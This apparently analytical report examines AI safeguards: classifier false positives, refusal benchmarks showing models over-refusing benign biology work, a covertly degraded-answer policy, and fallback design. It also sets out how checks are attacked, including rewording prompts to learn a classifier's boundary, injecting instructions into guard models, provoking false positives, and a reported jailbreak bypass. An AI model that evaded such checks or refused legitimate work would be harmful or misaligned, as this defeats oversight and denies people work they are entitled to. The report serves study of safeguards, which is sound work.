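Garby and colleagues' banking agent, RANDORI, is designed to complete some of the tasks that strict policies block. Before seeing any untrusted data, its planning model can mark certain untrusted values that the program may treat as trusted. With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, the agent failed to resist the attack in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request.

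The invoice for work never done poses the same problem. A data-flow rule that blocked the false request would also block the genuine one. When Garby and colleagues removed RANDORI's ability to mark values as trusted, the attack failed, but completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus.

APPA also looks for ways to continue when a check fails. It can have a person, a fixed rule or another model approve a single call without giving the agent lasting permission. In tests, it completed 64.2 to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Even if those runs were independent, this result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.2%.

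### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's policies are Python functions, and whoever deploys the agent must make sure they suit its tools. *SPA* (2026) notes that the security of such designs depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Suppose the company gives its assistant a tool for editing the list of approved accounts but forgets to write a policy for that tool. The assistant could then add an attacker's account and pay it without breaking the payment rule.

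Software can help write and check policies. For *Environment Steering*, a language model drafted policies from the user's request and people checked them by hand. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, which uses a logic solver to compare a new policy with the old one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while changes that add permissions need approval.

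A policy that examines one call at a time can't easily require a later action, such as recording every payment in the accounts before the assistant finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT handles such requirements by checking every path through the program before it runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

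### A fixed formula for text similarity

DonkeyRail, the guardrail whose threshold failed on new tasks in the previous section, is meant to catch malicious instructions that spread when one email agent copies them into a message and another reads it. It gives each reply a score between 0 and 1 by combining three standard measures of how many words and phrases the reply shares with the records the agent retrieved. Its developers fitted the weights to examples, but the formula is now fixed, so the same texts always get the same score.

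*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, published in November 2026, tested DonkeyRail with two OpenAI models as the agents. In some tasks, records contained a hidden instruction to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Other tasks were harmless, and in half of them the user explicitly asked the agent to quote a record or reuse it as a template.

| Threshold | Working instructions missed (GPT-6 Luna) | Harmless replies flagged (GPT-6 Luna) | Harmless replies flagged (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
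|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 0.5 | 8 of 19 | 70 of 192 | 98 of 192 |
| Set for no alerts on 192 calibration replies | 18 of 19 | 15 of 192 | 69 of 192 |

GPT-6.1 Sol never passed on a working instruction, so there were none to detect. The new templates and record formats presumably explain some of the false alarms in the second row, but the formula also measures copying, which predicts harm poorly in these tasks. One reply with a score of only 0.013 made the next two agents carry out the hidden instruction. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged every reply that correctly reproduced a whole record at the user's request.

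Some cases can't be decided from the text alone, however well it is measured. The study also includes 64 pairs of cases with identical tasks, records and replies, where a separate policy allows the reply in one case and forbids it in the other. A check that uses only the text must give both cases the same verdict, so it gets 64 of the 128 right, while one that also uses the policy gets all 128 right. Similarly, the invoice rule needs the finance department's list because the text of an invoice doesn't show whether the company has approved the account.

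## After a flag: fallbacks, blocked users and the cost of false positives

The invoice rule holds a doubtful payment until a person reviews it. People can't review every flag from a chatbot with millions of users, so its developer has to decide in advance what the software does after a flag. When harm is rare, most flags fall on harmless users, so this decision mostly affects them.

| What the system does | Cost to a harmless user | What a hostile user learns |
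|---|---|---|
| Refuses before answering | No answer | This wording failed |
| Stops in mid-answer | A wait, then an unfinished answer | Roughly where the answer crossed the line, plus the text already shown |
| Pauses and checks again | A delay, if the second check clears the answer | Possibly that the first check reacted |
| Switches to a weaker model | A worse answer | This wording failed, if the switch is visible |
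| Asks for verified access | Paperwork, a wait and perhaps a rejection | Which kinds of work need verification |
| Secretly weakens the answer | A bad answer that looks normal | Nothing directly |

A hostile user who sees that a request was flagged may try another wording. Developers can respond by judging the account as well as the request. OpenAI may monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or ban the account. The company admits that this approach is imprecise, since a security researcher's normal work can look like a series of attempted attacks. Businesses that build on its models can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole product.

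A fallback to a weaker model is less bad for a harmless user than a refusal, but it also gives the developer a reason to flag more requests. In the earlier example, a miss was 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, and the best threshold was 0.001. If a weaker answer is only a fifth as bad as a refusal, the best threshold becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 999), or about 0.0002. The system then flags any request with at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful, instead of 1 in 1,000. Each false positive does less damage, but there are more of them, so harmless users as a group could end up better or worse off. The calculation assumes that the weaker model's answer is of no use to an attacker.

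### Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model. At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions in its early data involved no fallback.

Anthropic made the biology classifier broad on purpose. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. One reason was that models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models in a test on viruses used to deliver gene therapies. They more accurately predicted how a genetic change would affect the virus's outer shell, and the same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests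 to Opus 4.8. The company later explained that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Releasing it with the broad classifier let programmers and office workers use Fable 5 sooner, but left biologists mostly using Opus.

In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative" and expected needless fallbacks to decline. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

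The effect of a flag also depended on how people used the model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. Through the API, the interface for programmers, a flag produced a refusal unless the developer had enabled the fallback. A false positive could therefore make a job fail in a developer's software when an app user would have received only a slightly worse answer.

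### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5's fourth restriction, on requests about developing frontier AI models, worked differently from the others. The model still answered, but Anthropic limited the quality of its answers without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic described this restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated there that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

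AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that he could lose access to the best tools for his work in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its top model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought "secret sabotage" strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

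Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy by June 11. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

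The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic did warn that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. But a hidden false positive does far more harm than a visible one. A user who sees a refusal can switch to another model, while a user who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend days looking for the fault in their own code. Anyone working on AI also had reason to doubt every answer, including the great majority that Anthropic hadn't altered. Anthropic would also have had to find its mistakes without users' help, because users can't report a false positive they don't notice.

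### More false positives in July, fewer in August

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after a reported bypass prompted US export controls. It restored access on July 1, having trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish how much more often.

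The August 7 revision of the biology classifier, by contrast, produced the 85% drop in fallbacks mentioned earlier. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and then generated new training data from it. It expected the biggest improvement for people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork, and for doctors and nurses with clinical questions.

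Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and flagged requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It defends the restriction on the grounds that much medical research involves dangerous material, so a malicious user can present a dangerous task as medical research. For example, researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic components of snake venom.

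Anthropic published no error rates for either version of the classifier, so the 85% figure is hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 biology requests used to trigger a fallback, 900 of them harmless and 100 of a kind that Anthropic meant to block. After the update, 150 still do. If the classifier still catches all 100 that it should, only 50 false positives remain, a drop of 94%. If it now misses half of them, 100 false positives remain, a drop of 89%. To calculate the false positive rate, outsiders would also need to know how many harmless biology requests never triggered a fallback.

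### Evaluators who could not tell which model had answered

Organisations that test AI models were among the first to encounter the fallbacks. Claude Code recorded the notice of a switch in a separate log instead of the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced it. The Batch's article collected the testers' figures from the launch period.

| What the testers or Anthropic measured | Share with a flag |
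|---|---|
| All users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI scored the model in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a standard test of graduate-level science. Accuracy was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as wrong. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after a flag, so the classifiers flagged at least that share of the test. On Vals AI's overall index, which contains little science, counting refusals as wrong lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

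The GPQA result also shows that a fallback can work well, since the combined score was the second highest of any model. Switching models may reduce performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with a 17.6% pass rate on tasks that involved a switch. The two groups contain different tasks, so the weaker model may not explain the whole gap.

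ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5 because it didn't want to hand over its private questions. Anthropic had begun to keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives. Testers also faced the problem that scores measured with the classifiers can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts a threshold, while removing the classifiers would mean testing a model that the public can't use.

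### Why the same check can have very different rates

The rates in the table all describe the same product in the same month, but they run from under 5% to nearly 100%. Part of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. If each request has the same independent chance r of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.05%, the rate Anthropic measured for its much narrower weapons classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the chance is 1% for a session of 20 requests and 4.9% for a session of 100. A company could describe that check as affecting one request in 2,000 or, if its users' sessions run to 100 requests, about one session in 20.

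The other part comes from averaging over people who do different work. Here is an invented service where 2% of sessions belong to biologists.

| | Biologists | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Requests per session | 20 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Share of requests flagged | 30% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Sessions with at least one flag | Over 99% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The operator could truthfully report that 97% of sessions had no flag, even though nearly every biologist was interrupted. If all the requests were harmless, the false positive rate would be 1.3% overall and 30% for biologists.

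When a check improves on average, some users may see no benefit. If most of Fable 5's biology fallbacks came from people asking about symptoms and homework, Anthropic could remove 85% of the fallbacks without changing anything for a virologist.

The chance of a flag also grows with the number of steps in an automated job. Suppose a drug-design program uses a model for 20 steps in a row and each step has a 5% chance of a flag. At least one flag will occur in 64% of runs, and if the software has no fallback, a single flag may make the whole run fail.

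### OpenAI's tenfold increase

OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released broadly in July 2026. The model's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this inconveniences harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

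The user therefore decides whether to accept a weaker model and always knows which one is answering. Anthropic's automatic switch saves effort and keeps an unattended task going, but a user who doesn't check the log may mistake Opus's work for Fable 5's. The automatic switch is better for an agent running overnight, while an evaluator would probably prefer to choose.

The "ten times" figure has no published baseline, and it covers potentially harmful activity, not harmless work. If the old safeguards flagged 1 request in 10,000, the new ones would flag about 1 in 1,000. If only 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, at least nine in ten of the new safeguards' flags would be mistaken. With a lower baseline, most of the flags could be correct.

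In biology, Sol's own refusals became less strict. In tests without the separate checks, Sol refused 1.1% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5. Its rate of unsafe responses to the most severe prompts rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. A developer with strong separate checks can accept this trade because the checks may still catch the extra unsafe answers but can't undo a needless refusal the model has already written.

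### Measuring refusals of ordinary research

A developer can estimate its false positive rate by reading a sample of flagged exchanges. Outsiders cannot see this traffic, so they write harmless requests and count the refusals. Their results depend heavily on which requests they choose.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 protein-design prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group describe the same kind of task but name different targets, so a difference in refusals should come from the target. In one group, the user asks for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein (benign), to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or to a bacterial toxin on a US list of dangerous agents (dual-use). Each of 19 models received every prompt five times in May 2026, and three other language models classified the responses.

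The study measured how well a model distinguishes the tiers using Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1, and a model that refuses both equally often scores 0.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
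| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Over all 141 prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama to 94.6% for Kimi. The overall rate is a poor guide to quality, since Grok had the highest J but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues call the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 a regression because refusals of benign prompts more than doubled while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. That criticism is fair for ordinary users, but the dual-use rate couldn't have improved, and the test included no jailbreaks, which a wider safety margin is partly meant to stop.

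It is also debatable whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, because they keep a legitimate research context. Someone who wants a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused a separate set of 15 prompts, which asked for help with plainly harmful goals, 96% of the time. Using these prompts instead of the dual-use ones in the calculation raises its J from 0.13 to 0.92.

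Most of the Claude refusals in RefusalBench probably came from separate checks. Of 2,223 refusals by the four Claude models, 99.8% had the same reason, a safety policy, which suggests they were standard messages rather than individually written ones. Weidener and colleagues tried four system prompts on 36 of the prompts. The Claude models' refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the three other models changed by 27 to 87 points. A sampled refusal depends on everything in the model's input, so a new system prompt can easily change it. A separate check is therefore more predictable, but a research company also can't get past it by explaining its work in the system prompt.

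Refusal rates varied by task even when the target was an ordinary human protein. The Claude models refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure, 84% of those about designing enzymes and all three about making proteins more stable.

### A second benchmark with a different answer

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, which SecureBio built. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand, and every prompt needed consensus approval in three rounds of review. The prompts belong to three sets, each with a recommended policy.

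| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Information that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody among general users |
| Biomedical research that others could misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues ran 52 models ten times on every prompt. They counted a response as a refusal if the API returned a refusal or content filter code. Otherwise, three small models voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for, and an answer with warnings still counted.

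Refusal rates on the first two sets combined ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the harmless set, most models refused less than 2% of prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% and Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes these refusals as errors of judgement near the boundary, since the questions were mostly on subjects such as virology and biosecurity. However, people who study viruses or teach biosecurity routinely need to ask such questions for their work.

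The two benchmarks give very different pictures of over-blocking, even for the same models.

| Model | Benign prompts refused in RefusalBench | Harmless prompts refused in BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | About 2% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |

RefusalBench's prompts are requests for practical help with protein design, while BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be shorter and more conceptual. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models also refuse conceptual questions more often than other developers' models, which fits the small gap for Sonnet 4.6 and the large one for GPT-5.5. Kimi's results are harder to explain, because it refused all of RefusalBench's plainly harmful prompts but less than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk ones. The two groups may have used services with different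 filters.

Safeguards can also change without a new model. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on July 2, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on high-risk prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%. None of its refusals in the first run came from the API, but almost all of those in the second did. Refusals of harmless prompts changed by no more than about 2 points. Google appears to have added a separate check that stopped many more dangerous requests. Over the same period, the refusal rate on high-risk prompts fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Grok 4.20, and stayed at 95% for Claude Opus 4.8.

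The Gemini result is encouraging, but 144 mostly conceptual questions could miss false positives in practical work, as GPT-5.5's two scores show. Newer models have the same pattern. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that Beam answered 97.2% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, while the comparison models answered 97.7 to 100%. It cautions that a high refusal rate on dangerous prompts doesn't show how much harm comes from refusing legitimate biology requests.

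*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to practical work by testing AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports significant refusal rates on the routine tasks and attributes them to checks that react to wording instead of biology. Such a check can refuse a harmless task because it contains an alarming keyword, yet miss a hazard inside a protein structure file. Lowering the check's threshold would produce more false positives on harmless tasks, and it might still miss the hazard in the file.

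A flag also prevents less harm if another company's model will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 high-risk prompts. SecureBio concludes that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available, and it estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. The BioTIER score doesn't measure whether an answer was correct or detailed, though, so a stronger model's answer could still be much more dangerous, and blocking it may also delay misuse somewhat.

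### Verified access

A vaccine researcher and someone with no stated purpose can send the same question about growing a virus. Even a better classifier needs information about the user to tell them apart, because the text is identical. Suppose such a question is harmful 1 time in 500 when it comes from the general public and 1 time in 20,000 when it comes from a verified laboratory. With a blocking threshold of 0.001, the system should block the question from the public and answer the one from the laboratory.

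OpenAI runs two programmes on this principle. Individuals and organisations can apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, which allows work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Trusted Access for Biology Research is open only to vetted organisations. Neither programme removes monitoring or permits the most dangerous help. Because accounts can be stolen, individual members of the cyber programme must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models.

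Anthropic's programmes for Fable 5's class of models took longer to reach most of the people its classifiers blocked. At launch, only existing partners, mainly organisations that defend important software, could use Mythos 5, the version without the cybersecurity safeguards. Penn told Axios there was no clear timeline for wider access. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a programme for life scientists, but other researchers in biology and chemistry remained limited to Opus models. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that the Life Sciences Verification Program was still invitation-only when Fable 5.1 came out on September 1.

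Life scientists can now apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, and security teams to a Cyber Verification Program that covers several Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For everyone else, the classifiers still run on every request to Fable 5 and 5.1, and Anthropic says on its help page that it is still working to reduce false positives. A student, a hobbyist or a researcher between jobs may have a good reason to ask about toxins but no institution to vouch for it.

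## How separate checks can be attacked, and what theory says they cannot do

An attacker who can't get verified access has to get past the checks. Separate checks fail in a few recurring ways. Each has a known defence, but the defence requires more computation, reduces privacy or causes more false positives.

### Checks that receive or understand too little

A check may miss a harmful exchange because it doesn't receive the part that makes the exchange harmful. Anthropic's first output classifier, for example, received only the answer. A check that examines one conversation at a time can't detect a task that a user has divided among several. The remedy is to give the check more text, such as the whole exchange or the account's history, but this takes more computation and requires the operator to store what users write. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to find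 attacks spread over many requests. The company promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person views it, but it still lost an evaluation by the ARC Prize Foundation because of the policy.

A check can also receive everything and still interpret it less well than the model does. Guards are usually much smaller than the models they protect, so they handle some languages, technical subjects and writing styles worse. A larger guard narrows the gap but needs more compute for every request. A probe reads the model's activations, so it benefits from the model's understanding, but the developer has to train a new probe for each model. Probes also miss some attacks, as Google found with attacks rewritten as stories.

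### Learning the boundary from the verdicts

Resending a prompt helps an attacker only against the parts of a system that involve a random draw. A fixed check that has blocked a prompt will block the same prompt again, unless rounding noise changes the result. If the prompt passes the check, each new try is another chance that the model will answer instead of refusing, and a check on the answer has to score a different text each time.

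A user can reword a request repeatedly to look for a version that passes the check, because each wording has its own score and each verdict shows which side of the threshold that score fell on. Suppose that attempts are independent and that one rewording in a thousand passes the check and produces a useful answer.

| Attempts | Chance of success with identical wording, once blocked | Chance of success with new wording each time |
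|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 0% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 63.2% |

The last column may be too low, since an attacker can use earlier verdicts to choose later wordings.

Account limits restrict how many attempts an attacker can make. If the operator suspends an account after 20 flags, an attacker has about a 2% chance of success with one account and would need 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. Opening 50 accounts takes effort, and the operator may notice that they all send similar requests. The limits also burden people such as security testers, whose ordinary work produces many flags. They protect much less if the guard is a public model, because anyone can study it privately.

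An operator can also review stored traffic after the answers have gone out. This is too late to block an answer, but it leaves time for slower checks and for comparing requests from different days, and the operator can then close accounts and retrain the classifier. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and difficult that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. This is reasonable against a cyberattack that needs hundreds of requests, but it helps much less when a single answer does the damage.

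Anthropic tested Fable 5 against an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could restart or go back whenever a check blocked it. Its safeguards resisted the attacker better than those of Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the test's tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex, realistic ones.

### Hostile text and provoked false positives

A guard that is a language model has to read text an attacker wrote, which may contain instructions meant for the guard. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on how this differs from older injection attacks. In those attacks, the software that executes commands can enforce a boundary between instructions and data, whereas a language model has no such boundary.

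Developers can train the guard on hostile examples, restrict its output to a verdict, or withhold the most persuasive text from it, as Anthropic does with the agent's explanations in Claude Code. But training needs new examples as attacks change, a guard restricted to a verdict can still give the wrong one, and a classifier that never receives explanations can't take account of a good one. A fixed rule has no instructions for an attacker to override, but it can't judge meaning.

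Some attackers may want a check to block legitimate work. An assistant that reads email or web pages reads text from strangers, and alarming text from a stranger could trigger a false positive that stops the user's work. If the operator suspends accounts automatically, an innocent user could lose access. A large safety margin makes this attack easier because milder text is enough to trigger a flag.

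The operator can reduce this risk by tracking who wrote each piece of text and counting only the user's own requests against the account. The operator can also have a person review each suspension, but this is slow. Tracking the origin of text, as CaMeL does, reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, and a check that gives less weight to strangers' text will miss more of the attacks in it.

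### The bypass report that took Fable 5 offline

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, participants in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner tested harmful cyber requests, each sent as a single message, both in plain wording and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of them. In the system card, Anthropic called breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

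Researchers at Amazon then reported a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of the report, the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, three days after launch.

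Accounts differ widely on how serious the bypass was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave full access to the cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak" and objected to recalling a commercial model over it. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research told Fortune that it wasn't geared towards offensive purposes. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government.

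To support its position, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and many others also found the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

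The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that wasn't available elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because someone who used it on harder targets might have obtained results that weaker models couldn't match. Anthropic didn't publish a test of that.

During the suspension, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, with more false positives in routine coding than before.

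Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, while CyberScoop quotes 99.9%. The difference matters if an attacker can retry, because ten times as many varied attempts would get through at 99% as at 99.9%. Anthropic also says that when the classifier fails, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

If Anthropic's own comparison is right, the new classifier probably helped little, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could already find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Its main benefit may have been ending the suspension.

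### What government testers and others found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, which may be why the verdict comes from Anthropic rather than CAISI. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the verdict is hard to reconcile with the charge that the original release was reckless.

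The UK AI Security Institute said in a December 2025 report that its testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they had examined, but that finding a universal jailbreak took several hours on newer models, up from minutes on earlier ones, according to Computer Weekly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. The institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in a brief test before launch.

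CAISI and the UK institute had also tested earlier versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says they found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, and that it used the findings to strengthen the system. The assessments don't necessarily conflict, because safeguards can be much stronger than most and still fail against experts with enough time.

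The cost of an attack is therefore more informative than whether one exists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimates by FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, of what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held throughout the test. FAR.AI published these results on July 29, so it is much too early to know how long the stronger safeguards will hold.

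### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the June dispute, companies and the government had no common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft standard for cybersecurity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
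|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

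The four scores add up to a provisional level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if an attacker could combine it with other known jailbreaks.

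Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious then, when no other tool could find it, but would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects it.

Amazon's technique would probably score at or near CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models captures everything the technique could do. It would score far higher if it gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. The scale can't settle this dispute without evidence of whether the technique gave users anything that other models couldn't.

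It also matters who assigns the score. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers dispute the severity of the jailbreaks that outsiders report and set their own timetables for fixing them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports such findings, so this is one side's view. Still, a scale that developers apply to their own products won't fully address the complaint. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

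### A theorem about filters outside the model

Red-teaming a check can reveal its flaws, but not whether a better check is possible. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some circumstances no better check is possible.

In this setting, a filter decides which prompts reach a powerful model that the operator doesn't trust. The operator can send the model any number of prompts while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or internal calculations when it runs. The filter must be much faster than the model. It must also accept nearly all prompts from an innocent source G, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything. G must produce varied text, with many possible prompts.

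The main theorem states that for any such prompt source G, there is a malicious source G′, about as fast as G, and a model M′ that produces harmful output when given prompts from G′. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish these prompts from those produced by G. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. The version in the proof starts with two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n and a starting number r. The solution is

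r^(2ᵗ) mod n

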